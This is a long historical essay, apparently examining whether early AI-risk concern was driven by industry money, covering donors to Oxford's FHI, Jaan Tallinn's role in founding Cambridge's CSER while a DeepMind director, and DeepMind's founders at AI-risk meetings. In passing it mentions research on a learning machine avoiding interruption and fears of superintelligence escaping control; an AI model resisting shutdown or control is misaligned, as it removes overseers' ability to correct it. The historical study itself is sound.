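On 26 January 2012, Sandberg (2012), in *Oxford*, sent a mailing list an advertisement for the Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". The fellowship, named after an investor, was a three-year post in the Future of Technology programme with a salary of £29,099 to £39,107. According to the advertisement, the holder would study the long-term future of machine intelligence, including its risks, but would not develop AI applications. A second fellowship in the same programme, named after James Martin,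 had the same salary. *New position with the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* describes its subject as the social and economic effects of technological change.

Daniel Dewey got the job and joined FHI in 2012. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (January 2015) still gave the fellowship as his title and listed his earlier affiliations as Google, Intel Labs Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. FHI's AI safety researcher therefore had a past job at Google as well as a salary from a technology investor, although the Google job would give him a continuing financial stake only if he had kept shares.

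No account of the fellowship gives the amount Tamas paid. In April 2014, Ó hÉigeartaigh described one large donation from Tamas that would fund Dewey until the summer of 2015. Three years at £77,000 a year comes to £231,000, close to the £225,000 that Sandberg says an unnamed private donor gave to supplement the Future of Technology programme, which included Dewey's post. The amount, programme and period all fit, so the unnamed donor was probably Tamas. Sandberg also mentions an Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety, which came before FHI's larger AI centres of 2016, but he gives neither a sum nor a starting date. This may have been another name for the same gift, or a separate one.

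Tamas funded the fellowship from his personal fortune, not with money from DST or Facebook. As an investor in internet companies, he still had closer ties to the industry than an ordinary philanthropist. Selman listed Facebook among the firms whose commercial interest had sped up AI by 2015, and DST had invested in the company years earlier. It is unclear whether Tamas personally held Facebook shares while Dewey was at FHI. Even if he did, funding one research fellow to write about the dangers of superintelligence was unlikely to raise their price in 2012, when investors valued Facebook for its advertising.

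The other private donors are mostly anonymous. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, drawing on the institute's own reports, lists three unnamed philanthropists and the Bright Horizons Foundation for 2008 to 2009, and about ten private donations for 2008 to 2010. In October 2014 FHI publicly thanked the Investling Group for a gift of undisclosed size. The total limits how much any unnamed donor could have given. If Tamas gave £225,000 of the £760,000, everyone else together gave £535,000 over about ten years, less than FHI spent in the year to April 2014. But a donor could have mattered a good deal in 2008, when the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Without names, nobody can check what business those early donors were in.

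### FHI's turn to AI

FHI's interest in AI predates 2009. Bostrom was writing about machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's future by 2001, four years before Martin's gift. In 2003 he described an AI that is told to improve a paperclip factory's output and ends up turning the Earth into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008. Sandberg says AI was among the dangers that most worried FHI's members in these years but was not yet a core part of their academic research. It became one over the next few years.

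| Date | Work on AI | New money |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2010 | Bostrom starts his book in 2009 and finds the AI chapter taking over | About ten private donations |
| January 2011 | FHI holds its first conference explicitly on AI and circulates an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* | None known |
| September 2011 | Stuart Armstrong joins and works on AI safety | Future of Technology programme begins |
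| 2012 | Dewey joins | Tamas's fellowship |
| May 2013 | AI research continues | Amlin project begins |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out | None known |
| 2015 | FHI plans a larger AI centre | FLI grants |

Every large gift with a known connection to AI came after FHI had begun to turn towards the subject. Tamas's fellowship appeared a year after the first AI conference, and the FLI grants came a year after *Superintelligence*. The timing is closer for the Future of Technology programme, which Sandberg says FHI secured in 2011, the year of that conference. Bostrom and the School may have been discussing it while he was writing the book. But he already had a manuscript to show people in January, and the School was a university body with a broad interest in future technology. The School now lists *Superintelligence* among the programme's publications, and the programme paid Bostrom's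 salary in 2014. The book was therefore written largely on university money, at least some of which came from a fortune made in computing.

Sandberg explains the change without mentioning money. He says that by 2010 the institute had published a great deal on cognitive enhancement, and its members thought the subject would matter less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. He was at the institute at the time, so he is well informed but also sympathetic to it.

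A sceptic could answer that researchers often take up a subject before it is funded, because they can see who might pay for it. FHI did want private donors. Someone at the institute complained, in an online comment that Sandberg quotes, that a shortage of private philanthropy forced it to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a blog post of November 2012, passed on an appeal from staff for donations large and small. Some readers who wanted to give would have been people in technology already worried about AI. But Ó hÉigeartaigh said in 2014 that FHI spent little time raising money from individuals, and private gifts never became its main income in these years, which makes it less likely that Bostrom chose AI to attract rich donors.

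The complaint about academic grants is better evidence of how money affected FHI, because the people concerned described the effect themselves. They said that in the early years they took on less relevant topics to pay the bills and had to write papers that conventional academics would recognise. During ENHANCE they delivered what the EU had paid for while trying to keep some time for the questions they cared about. Most of the funding pressure that pulled FHI away from existential risk came from public and academic bodies.

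By 2014, funding constrained some researchers more than others. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they believed was most important, while the other researchers faced "fairly substantial constraints" from institutional funders. Bostrom's pay came from the School and Dewey's from Tamas, and both men worked on AI. The post Tamas funded had superintelligence in its title, and the people who applied presumably thought the subject was worth three years of work, so he did not need to tell Dewey what to conclude.

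This is close to the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, except that a private individual did the selecting. FHI was small enough that one salary made a visible difference. Around October 2012, the institute advertised a research position and found four applicants it wanted to hire, but it could afford only one. It hired another a year later. A donor willing to pay for AI research could decide whether such an applicant spent the year working on AI risk or doing something else.

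## Jaan Tallinn's money and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and technology investor who grew rich as a founding engineer of the internet telephone service Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with two Cambridge professors, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. He was also a director of DeepMind at the time. At Oxford, by contrast, a technology investor paid for one post on superintelligence at an institute that philosophers had already built.

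### How the founders came together

Tallinn got his interest in AI risk from Yudkowsky. According to Popular Science's 2018 profile, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he came across one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, wrote a program to put the rest in date order, and spent most of a year reading them. The two met in California in 2009 and talked for four hours. Tallinn then gave Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000 and FHI more than $310,000, though the profile does not date the gifts to FHI.

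In an April 2026 interview on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, Tallinn said his early strategy was to support the few existing groups and to spread awareness, "especially in academia". He gave CSER as an example.

Price met Tallinn by chance. Tallinn told him that, when he felt pessimistic, he expected AI to kill him before heart disease or cancer could. When the University of Cambridge announced the planned centre in November 2012, Price traced his interest in AGI to this meeting. He had been intrigued that someone "with his feet so firmly on the ground in the industry" took the danger so seriously. He introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had worried about catastrophe in general for a decade. Whitehead, in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*, notes that Rees, in his 2003 book, put the chance of civilisation ending this century as high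 as 50:50.

Price took up machine intelligence because Tallinn, who came from the technology industry, persuaded him, whereas Bostrom at Oxford had been writing about it years before any technology investor paid for work on it at FHI. CSER is therefore a poor example of academics worrying about AI before industry did. But the worry did not originate in industry either, since Tallinn had learned of the risk from a writer at a small non-profit before DeepMind existed.

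### Three years of looking for money

The founders announced CSER before it had premises, staff or long-term funding, and in December 2012 they were asking for support on its website. About nine months later, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities agreed to house it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's manager, also became acting manager of CSER.

Tallinn's seed money paid FHI for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time and covered lectures, workshops, publicity and grant applications. Popular Science puts Tallinn's first outlay at close to $200,000, or roughly £125,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that a researcher cost FHI £77,000 a year, so this would have employed one person for about a year and a half.

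In January 2013 the two centres applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", to be led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The application passed two rounds and failed in the last. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported this in an update that also thanked two new donors. Matt Wage worked in finance and gave to causes his own research suggested were most important. Victoria Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies. Their gifts paid for the centre to continue its activities for another year.

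CSER had no postdoctoral researchers until September 2015, according to its *About us* page. A three-year grant, which the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists under Price's name, began the next month. In December the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, made a much larger award of £10 million for a separate Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) reported. Cambridge would house the new centre, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners. The Future of Life Institute noted that the trust made the award for a proposal developed with Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director.

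| Funder | What the money was for | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Setting up CSER, events, fundraising, part of a manager's time | From 2012 | Close to $200,000 |
| Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz | Another year of similar work | Probably 2014 | CSER gave no figure |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | Research on extreme technological risk | October 2015 to September 2018 | Not known |
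| Leverhulme Trust | A separate centre on AI | Awarded December 2015 | £10 million over ten years |

No company appears among these funders, although CSER was following up leads in industry in 2013. The largest sum for work on AI came from a charity and was about eighty times Tallinn's seed gift. His gift still mattered more than its size suggests, because it paid for the manager who helped win the later award. In a later notice, *Fundraising Success*, CSER thanked several more funders without giving sums. They included a fund of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had also co-founded.

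### A seat on DeepMind's board

Tallinn was a director of DeepMind as well as an adviser. Companies House, the British register of companies, lists his term as 23 December 2011 to 24 January 2014. British law requires directors to promote the success of their company for the benefit of its shareholders. Tallinn had that duty while also a founder of CSER for the last fourteen months of his term.

Tallinn has since said that he took no part in DeepMind's first investment round. His investment fund joined the second and third, and ended with about 1% of the company. Filings at Companies House show that DeepMind issued shares on 28 December 2011, five days after he became a director, and twice more by the end of February 2012. He probably first invested during those months, most of a year before the Cambridge announcement. The third round is harder to date, but DeepMind's last share issue before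 the sale was on 2 December 2013.

Google reportedly paid around $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014. DeepMind had 16,406,358 shares, according to an analysis of its shareholder records published by Pulse Nigeria. If every share earned the same price, a 1% holding was worth about $6 million, which Tallinn may have had to split with partners in the fund. All six directors left the board on the day Google's representatives joined it, and Tallinn had no known stake in DeepMind afterwards. A short biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls him a "former investor in and director of" the company.

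Tallinn invested in firms whose technology he feared to "displace money that doesn't care", as he put it in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He hoped that worried shareholders could steer the companies towards safety. He now thinks this plan failed, because companies that were concerned in private avoided any public step to address the problem.

The plan was weak from the start because Tallinn's 1% holding in DeepMind displaced very little other money. Founders Fund, the investment firm of the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, owned about 27% at the sale. Tallinn's board seat gave him more of a voice, but he was one of five directors, later six, and three of the others were DeepMind's founders. But his small investment also did little to speed DeepMind up. Critics often tell Tallinn that someone worried about AI should not invest in it. He has replied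 that they wrongly assume AI would not have happened, or not nearly as fast, without him. However, he accepts that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory. In that theory, people should choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons as they do, so Tallinn would have to consider the combined investment of all worried investors, which would not be small.

Tallinn handled a similar choice differently a decade later, when he led Anthropic's first investment round but turned down a seat on its board. He explained on Manifold that he saw the seat as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere. By that standard, he also had a conflict of interest in 2012 and 2013.

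### The advisers and their companies

CSER collected eminent names quickly. Whitehead counted 26 scientists among its supporters around the time of its first public lecture, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the zoologist Robert May and the geneticist George Church. Most of the advisers CSER named were academics. Three had made careers in business:

- Hermann Hauser co-founded Acorn Computers and the venture capital firm Amadeus Capital Partners.
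- David Cleevely was a telecommunications entrepreneur, and the founding director of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.
- Elon Musk ran the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla, and owned shares in DeepMind until Google bought it.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's notice welcoming Musk mentions SpaceX, Tesla and his warnings about AI, but not DeepMind. The notice is undated, so he may have already sold his DeepMind shares when it was published.

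Advisers mainly lent CSER their reputations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, Price said the founders had chosen highly respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". A few did more. Dasgupta put his name to the European grant application as one of its leaders. In May 2014, according to Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014), three advisers, Hawking, the cosmologist Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, joined the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek in a public call for more research on the risks of AI. Russell had joined CSER's board along with the philosopher Peter Singer.

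An adviser of this kind had little control over research, especially while CSER had no researchers. A business career could even add to an adviser's appeal. Price had found Tallinn's warning more credible because it came from someone in the industry, and others may have reacted to Musk in the same way. Critics of the AI companies now treat that kind of background as a reason for doubt.

### What CSER said about AI

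CSER had no research staff until late 2015, so most of its public statements about AI came from its founders and advisers, in lectures, interviews and articles. Its fullest early statement was the university's 2012 announcement, which mentions biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change but explains only the danger from AI.

Price and Tallinn argued there that brains prove that matter can think and that the complexity required fits inside a skull. They thought it irresponsible to assume that computers, which keep growing more complex, will never reach that level. In their view, once computers can write programs as well as people can, an intelligence explosion might leave humans behind permanently. Price compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment, though people bear them no ill will.

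This is more of an argument than the AAAI panel offered for its scepticism, but it has a gap, because a computer as complex as a brain still needs the right program, and building faster chips does not show how to write it. Price and Tallinn stressed how uncertain their projections were, which they treated as a reason for research. They did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had a broader research agenda than its publicity suggested. Its *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*, which describes the Templeton project, lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and ecological collapse alongside advanced AI. In 2015 CSER helped organise the Puerto Rico conference on AI, but it was also involved in Vatican workshops on sustainability and climate, which it says informed the Pope's encyclical on climate change.

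Tallinn cared about CSER's other subjects mainly because they could draw people to AI risk. "Those are really just gateway drugs," he told Popular Science in 2018. He hoped people who came because of climate change would stay because of superintelligence. Rees and Dasgupta clearly wanted to study the environment for its own sake, so Tallinn's priorities did not take over the agenda. His priorities may have had more effect on which risk the founders put first when they introduced CSER to the public.

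### The conflict of interest

CSER fits the hype argument better than the AAAI panel or FHI does. Tallinn had shares in DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI, and he helped to fund CSER, whose founders told the public that AGI might be one of the great turning points in history. If such statements had raised DeepMind's sale price by $20 million, or about 3%, his fund's stake would have gained $200,000, as much as he gave CSER.

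On Manifold, Tallinn said that many AI company leaders who acknowledge existential risk sincerely believe in it, but that acknowledging it also makes them more legitimate to their own staff, while leaders who dismiss it find it harder to hire talented people. He was talking about companies in 2026, but DeepMind in 2012 also depended on recruiting a small number of unusual researchers, some of whom may have liked the idea that their work was important enough to be dangerous.

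The 2012 announcement introduced Tallinn as a former software engineer and co-founder of Skype but did not mention that he was a director of DeepMind, so readers could not have weighed his ties to the company. It also named no company that was trying to build AGI. This suggests a concern other than hype, that a DeepMind director might prefer a general discussion of AI risk to one about DeepMind. There may be an innocent explanation, since DeepMind was then a small private firm and the announcement was about the coming century. Even so, Tallinn had both shares and a leadership role in DeepMind, and disclosure forms like those EASE publishes cover both.

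The main reply to the charge of hype is that Tallinn was concerned about superintelligence before he invested in DeepMind. He was reading about it by 2007, and in 2009 he was giving money to people who warned about it, two years before he joined DeepMind's board. His concern seems to be why he bought the shares. The gift to CSER would also have been an odd way to promote DeepMind. It paid for workshops and grant applications at a centre that did not advertise the company, and a public that took CSER's warnings seriously might have demanded rules that cost DeepMind money.

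The dates are strong evidence that Tallinn was sincere, but weaker evidence about whether his stake affected what he wanted CSER to do about the danger, such as whether it should ask companies to slow down. A founder with no shares might have asked for the same research in the same mild terms, as Bostrom's institute did. Price and Rees had no known stake in DeepMind, and nothing they said in 2012 seems shaped by a shareholder's interests.

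Price and Rees were also well placed to disagree with Tallinn, because neither relied on him for a salary. Price held a university chair and Rees was an emeritus professor. The Education Reform Act 1988 protected academics at older British universities from losing their jobs for putting forward controversial or unpopular opinions. Such protections limit a donor's power over what professors conclude, but don't stop him from helping to choose the subject. Tallinn had more say than most donors, because he was one of the three founders who guided the acting manager, and his gift paid for part of that manager's time. Neither the university's announcement nor CSER's funding update mentions any conditions on the gift, or any arrangement for Tallinn to step aside when CSER discussed AI companies.

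## DeepMind's founders at research meetings on AI risk, 2009 to 2014

By the time Tallinn joined DeepMind's board in December 2011, two of the company's three founders had been going to meetings about advanced AI for more than a year. Shane Legg had lectured on its dangers in 2009, when he was still a university researcher, and Demis Hassabis had spoken at conferences held by the Singularity Institute and FHI. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, does not appear in the accounts of these meetings.

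| Date | Meeting and host | Audience | Founder and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2009 | Public lecture in London, UK branch of Humanity+ | 50 people, free entry | Legg, researcher at University College London (UCL) |
| 10 March 2010 | Seminar, Oxford Martin School | Not known | Legg, still at UCL |
| 14–15 August 2010 | Singularity Summit in San Francisco, Singularity Institute | About 600, mostly paying | Hassabis, about to found DeepMind |
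| 16–17 August 2010 | Workshop on copying minds into computers, San Francisco | Small | Hassabis, listed as a speaker |
| January 2011 | Winter Intelligence Conference, FHI | Researchers, number not known | Hassabis, for DeepMind |
| December 2012 | Two linked AGI conferences in Oxford, FHI | AGI and risk researchers | None named |
| September 2013 | Philosophy and Theory of AI in Oxford, FHI | Philosophers and computer scientists | None named |
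| February 2015 | Bostrom's talk at DeepMind, London | Presumably staff | None named |

The last talk falls outside the period. The University of Oxford dated it to September 2014 but seems to have confused it with another talk.

### Legg's doctorate and the Halloween lecture

Legg, a New Zealander, trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before returning to academia in 2003. Wood (2009) gave these details in *Machine super intelligence*, his announcement of Legg's London lecture. Legg's academic years therefore fell between two periods in industry. But the Swiss National Science Foundation, a public body, funded his doctoral research under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter at an AI institute near Lugano.

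Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that starts with no information about its surroundings. At each step, AIXI assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate and that fits its observations so far, with more weight for shorter programs. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward under this weighting. The calculation would take infinite computing power, so nobody can build AIXI, but mathematicians can prove theorems about how it would behave.

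In Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, the two men used the same ideas to define intelligence itself:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but an agent has to do well in a great many of them to get close to the top score.

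In the last chapter of his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) pointed out that a superintelligent machine could, by this definition, achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He thought this would bring it close to absolute power, which it might use well or badly.

Legg first argued that human intelligence is not the upper limit. A brain runs on about 25 watts and has to fit in a skull, while a supercomputer could already use 10 megawatts. Signals in a microchip travel about four million times faster than signals along a nerve fibre. He then considered how people might build such a machine by scaling down AIXI, simulating a brain or imitating evolution. A simulation would need only the basic parts of the brain, correctly connected, even if nobody understood how the whole brain worked. (Price and Tallinn, arguing at Cambridge four years later, gave no such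 answer to where the right program would come from.) Legg claimed only that it was not obvious that all these methods would fail. Because the consequences would be immense and people have historically been slow to settle ethical questions, he thought they should start preparing before the machines looked likely.

Legg, then an academic, described the subject as "almost taboo" among researchers. To show that some serious people were interested, he listed the speakers at a 2007 Singularity Institute conference, much as Price was later impressed by Tallinn's background. The speakers included the investor Peter Thiel, an IBM engineer and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, so company staff were already at these meetings three years before DeepMind existed.

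By October 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at UCL's Gatsby Unit, which studies the brain mathematically. On Halloween he gave a lecture to the UK branch of Humanity+, a group interested in using technology to overcome human limits. Wood (2009), who chaired the meeting, wrote in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that Legg spent most of the afternoon on AI methods, including a simplified version of AIXI that had learned noughts and crosses and Pac-Man without being given a strategy for either. Legg set out what he called the "Halloween Scenario" only on the last of his 43 slides.

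Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a million billion operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep networks, and neuroscientists would largely understand how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building AI modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results and be given time to run their programs on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop machine. He thought a program nearly as capable as a person might then suddenly become far more capable, with unpredictable consequences. He expected that nobody would yet have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", a way to guarantee that an AI stays safe for people however intelligent it becomes.

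Legg and Hassabis met at UCL that year, according to TIME. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, says they bonded at a lecture Legg gave on the dangers of such machines. The Halloween lecture matches in date, place and subject, but Wood's report of it does not mention Hassabis. In March 2010, eight months before DeepMind's official founding, Legg spoke at the Oxford Martin School, which housed FHI. His subject was the brain's architecture and its lessons for AGI, according to the school's announcement, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence* (2010).

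### The Singularity Summit of 2010

The Singularity Institute's 2010 Summit was a much larger and more commercial event. The Foresight Institute (2010), a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, expected up to 1,100 people, but *The Singularity Summit 2010 (day 1)* (2010), a blog post by an attendee, put the number at six hundred. The Lifeboat Foundation said that tickets counted as donations to the Singularity Institute's research and that the usual audience included entrepreneurs. The programme ranged from brain implants to a magician who exposed frauds. In an online listing, michaelanissimov (2010) advertised the Summit as "where Founders meet", so looking for money there would not have seemed unusual.

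Hassabis was 34 when he spoke at a conference funded by Thiel. His games company had failed, and he had recently finished a doctorate in neuroscience. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and calls his lecture an "alibi" because he wanted a minute with Thiel. Hassabis has confirmed much of this, telling The Sunday Times that he spent months planning how to use that minute, which he got at Thiel's house in California after the event. Many of the hundreds of guests had something to pitch, so he talked about chess instead. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) credits that conversation with winning him Thiel's investment. Thiel provided £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised.

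Hassabis's lecture was about how to build AGI. He said that some researchers had tried to write down the rules of thought, which he considered too subtle to capture that way, while others had tried to copy the brain's wiring, which he thought was the wrong level of detail. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep and drawing general lessons from them. His first slide had the DeepMind logo in a corner, which was the name's first public appearance.

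Hodson reports no warning about AI in this lecture, and a warning would have been an odd way to win over Thiel, who had said at the previous year's Summit that his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, adds that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because its aims were so unfashionable. At the one meeting where a DeepMind founder clearly came to raise money, he seems to have relied on scientific ambition and chess, not the talk of catastrophe one would expect from the hype argument.

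Hassabis was also on the programme of a workshop held over the next two days. The organisers, Advancing Substrate-Independent Minds (ASIM, 2010), gave him ten minutes in a session whose subjects included AGI and artificial limbs. The slot seems to have had little fundraising value, so he probably had some interest in the research community as well.

### The Oxford conferences, 2011 to 2013

Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011, when DeepMind was two months old. Sandberg's history of the institute includes a photograph of him there, with a caption that describes him as from "the newly founded DeepMind". A company founder was present when academics at Oxford began to organise around the subject. An early draft of *Superintelligence* circulated there, so he may have been among the book's first readers.

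Academics were discussing AI risk before DeepMind existed. A list of talks from the Future of Humanity Institute includes a keynote on "Existential Risks and Artificial Intelligence" at the Singularity Summit of May 2006, almost certainly by Bostrom. Legg finished his thesis in 2008, and Bostrom began his book in 2009. But FHI had no researcher hired specifically to work on AI safety until Stuart Armstrong arrived in September 2011, ten months after DeepMind's founding. Defenders would therefore be right to say that academics had described the danger before DeepMind existed, but wrong to say that universities already had an established field of research on it, because the field and the company developed at the same time and shared some people.

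FHI's contact with larger companies began earlier still, at least two years before DeepMind was founded. In August 2008 someone from FHI, almost certainly Bostrom, discussed existential risks with Martin Rees at Science Foo Camp, an informal gathering at Google's headquarters that Google organised with the journal *Nature* and the publisher O'Reilly. In May 2010 Sandberg gave a talk at Google on simulating whole brains. Attendance is the weakest kind of industry tie, and neither event gave FHI any known stake in Google's success.

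Hassabis would have had time to influence *Superintelligence* after seeing a draft, since Bostrom had three and a half years left to revise it. But the subject was already set. By October 2011 Bostrom was giving talks called "Superintelligence: The Control Problem", on how people could keep control of a superintelligent machine. A founder who hoped to profit from AGI might have been expected to ask for less emphasis on that problem, or at least for a more hopeful answer, but there is no record of Hassabis asking for either.

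Company involvement is harder to trace at the next two meetings. In December 2012 FHI hosted the main annual conference on AGI, followed by a conference on its possible impacts. Sandberg mentions nobody from a company at either. In September 2013 FHI hosted Philosophy and Theory of AI, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. Sandberg describes the group as academics in philosophy and computer science. Much of the credit for these conferences goes to the philosopher Vincent Müller. He joined FHI because of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, a university programme that also paid Bostrom's salary in 2014.

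Sandberg listed only the best-known participants. DeepMind was still independent and hiring researchers in London, about an hour away, and an AGI conference would have been an obvious place to find people who took its goal seriously. Without a full list of participants, we cannot tell whether it sent anyone. The known record supports a company presence in 2011 but does not settle whether there was one in 2012 or 2013.

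### Bostrom's talks at companies and Oxford's claim of influence

By 2014 Bostrom was presenting his finished argument to technology companies. In March he spoke about superintelligence at a Google event in Brussels, two months after Google announced it was buying DeepMind. He toured the United States after his book came out in July, and in September he spoke at Google's headquarters, Microsoft Research (where Horvitz worked), Harvard and a public hall in Seattle.

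The University of Oxford dates a talk by Bostrom at DeepMind to the same month, probably by mistake. Its *AI*, a case study on FHI's work for the 2021 round of a national research assessment that helps decide British universities' public funding, listed "Professor Bostrom's talk at Google Deepmind (22 September 2014)" as evidence of engagement with industry. FHI's own list has no such talk in 2014 and dates his talk at DeepMind to February 2015. The blog post *Nick Bostrom* (2014) reproduces the description of a video, released on 22 September, of Bostrom speaking in Google's series of author talks. Whoever compiled the case study probably used that video's date and recorded the Google talk as one at DeepMind.

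The mistake matters a little because this talk is the only contact with DeepMind before 2016 that the case study specifically cites. If the talk took place in February 2015, it came after the Puerto Rico conference and more than a year after the sale was announced, so it cannot be evidence that Bostrom shaped DeepMind's thinking while the company was young.

Oxford claimed more broadly that FHI researchers had "worked closely" with organisations including DeepMind, and had contributed to their developing policies on ethical AI. The best evidence is a 2016 paper by Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau on how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Orseau praised the collaboration and called it one of the first steps towards AI safety research. FHI staff also contributed to a 2020 report led by OpenAI on how outsiders could check AI companies' claims,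 and OpenAI promised to adopt several of its recommendations. These are examples of academic influence on companies, but both date from after 2015.

Universities earn credit in this assessment by showing that they influenced others, so Oxford had a reason to emphasise its contacts but none to consider whether DeepMind had influenced FHI. Researchers who want to keep writing papers with a company may become less willing to criticise it. This is more of a concern for 2016 than for 2011, when Hassabis had little to offer a university institute beyond a talk.

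Oxford's case study also says that before *Superintelligence* there was "a distinct lack of rigorous mainstream and academic exploration" of what AGI would mean, which counts against the view that concern about AI risk began in universities. The university was promoting its own book and overlooked work such as Legg's, but Legg had complained of much the same neglect in 2008. If Oxford is even roughly right, DeepMind had existed for more than three years before the subject had much standing in universities.

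### Money, recruits and shared worry

There is good evidence that the founders used this community to raise money, at least at the Summit. DeepMind's early investors also included two of the community's main patrons, Thiel and Tallinn. Thiel hoped AI would arrive sooner, while Tallinn hoped to make it safer. Legg's reputation for taking the danger seriously may have helped persuade Tallinn to invest. This is the best reason to think that warning about AI was commercially useful to DeepMind, though Tallinn's concern was sincere and Legg's probably was too.

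The evidence on recruitment is weaker. Hodson describes Hassabis as very good at attracting talent, but neither Hodson nor Sandberg names anyone DeepMind hired through one of these meetings. Legg had already thanked Orseau, the company's co-author on the 2016 paper, among the colleagues in his thesis, so that connection came from ordinary AI research.

Legg had no company in 2008, and his Halloween lecture was free, so fundraising does not explain why he began warning people about AI. He won a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize, but only after completing his doctorate. He kept up the warnings once he had something to lose, telling an interviewer on the LessWrong forum in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. He later led DeepMind's technical team on AGI safety. Like Tallinn, he was worried about AI before he held shares in an AI company.

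There is less evidence of early concern about AI risk for Hassabis, and most of it comes from people looking back. His 2010 lecture was about building AGI. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to develop superintelligence. Someone who held that belief and was worried about AI would have to raise money and hire the best people, so his fundraising is little evidence of whether the worry was real. The belief is also convenient for the head of an AI company, since it implies that the safest plan is for his laboratory to win.

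Legg's own scenario shows the difficulty with this plan. He had predicted that many groups would work on AI modelled on the brain and that the theory needed to make it safe would not be ready. A year later he helped found such a group, which combined neural networks with learning from reward. Wood had suggested responding to the lecture by moving researchers into Friendly AI or finding reasons to think there was more time, but had doubts about both. Legg may have thought that a laboratory with worried founders was better than one without. Critics can reasonably dispute that judgment, but he had reached his view of the danger as an academic, before he had a company to promote.

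## Google's purchase of DeepMind and the promised ethics board

Hassabis spoke publicly about how to build AGI, but in private he also discussed its dangers, and at least one such conversation led to an investment in DeepMind. In 2012 he met Elon Musk at a conference organised by Peter Thiel's investment fund, and later visited him at SpaceX. Over lunch, Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars in case a war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation wiped out humanity on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because superintelligent machines might decide to get rid of people. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk sat silent for almost a minute, decided Hassabis might be right, and promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor what it was doing.

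This lunch probably fits the hype argument better than any other event of these years. The head of an AI company described AI as a threat to the species and gained an investor. But the warning also hurt DeepMind later, since Musk tried to block its sale and then helped found a rival. A few weeks after the lunch, Musk told Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, about DeepMind. He kept raising the dangers of AI with Page, who dismissed them.

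### The terms of the sale

Page wanted DeepMind for what its programs could do. He saw a demonstration of one that had learned to play Atari games such as Space Invaders and Breakout. Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company by the end of 2012, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) based on interviews with more than 80 people.

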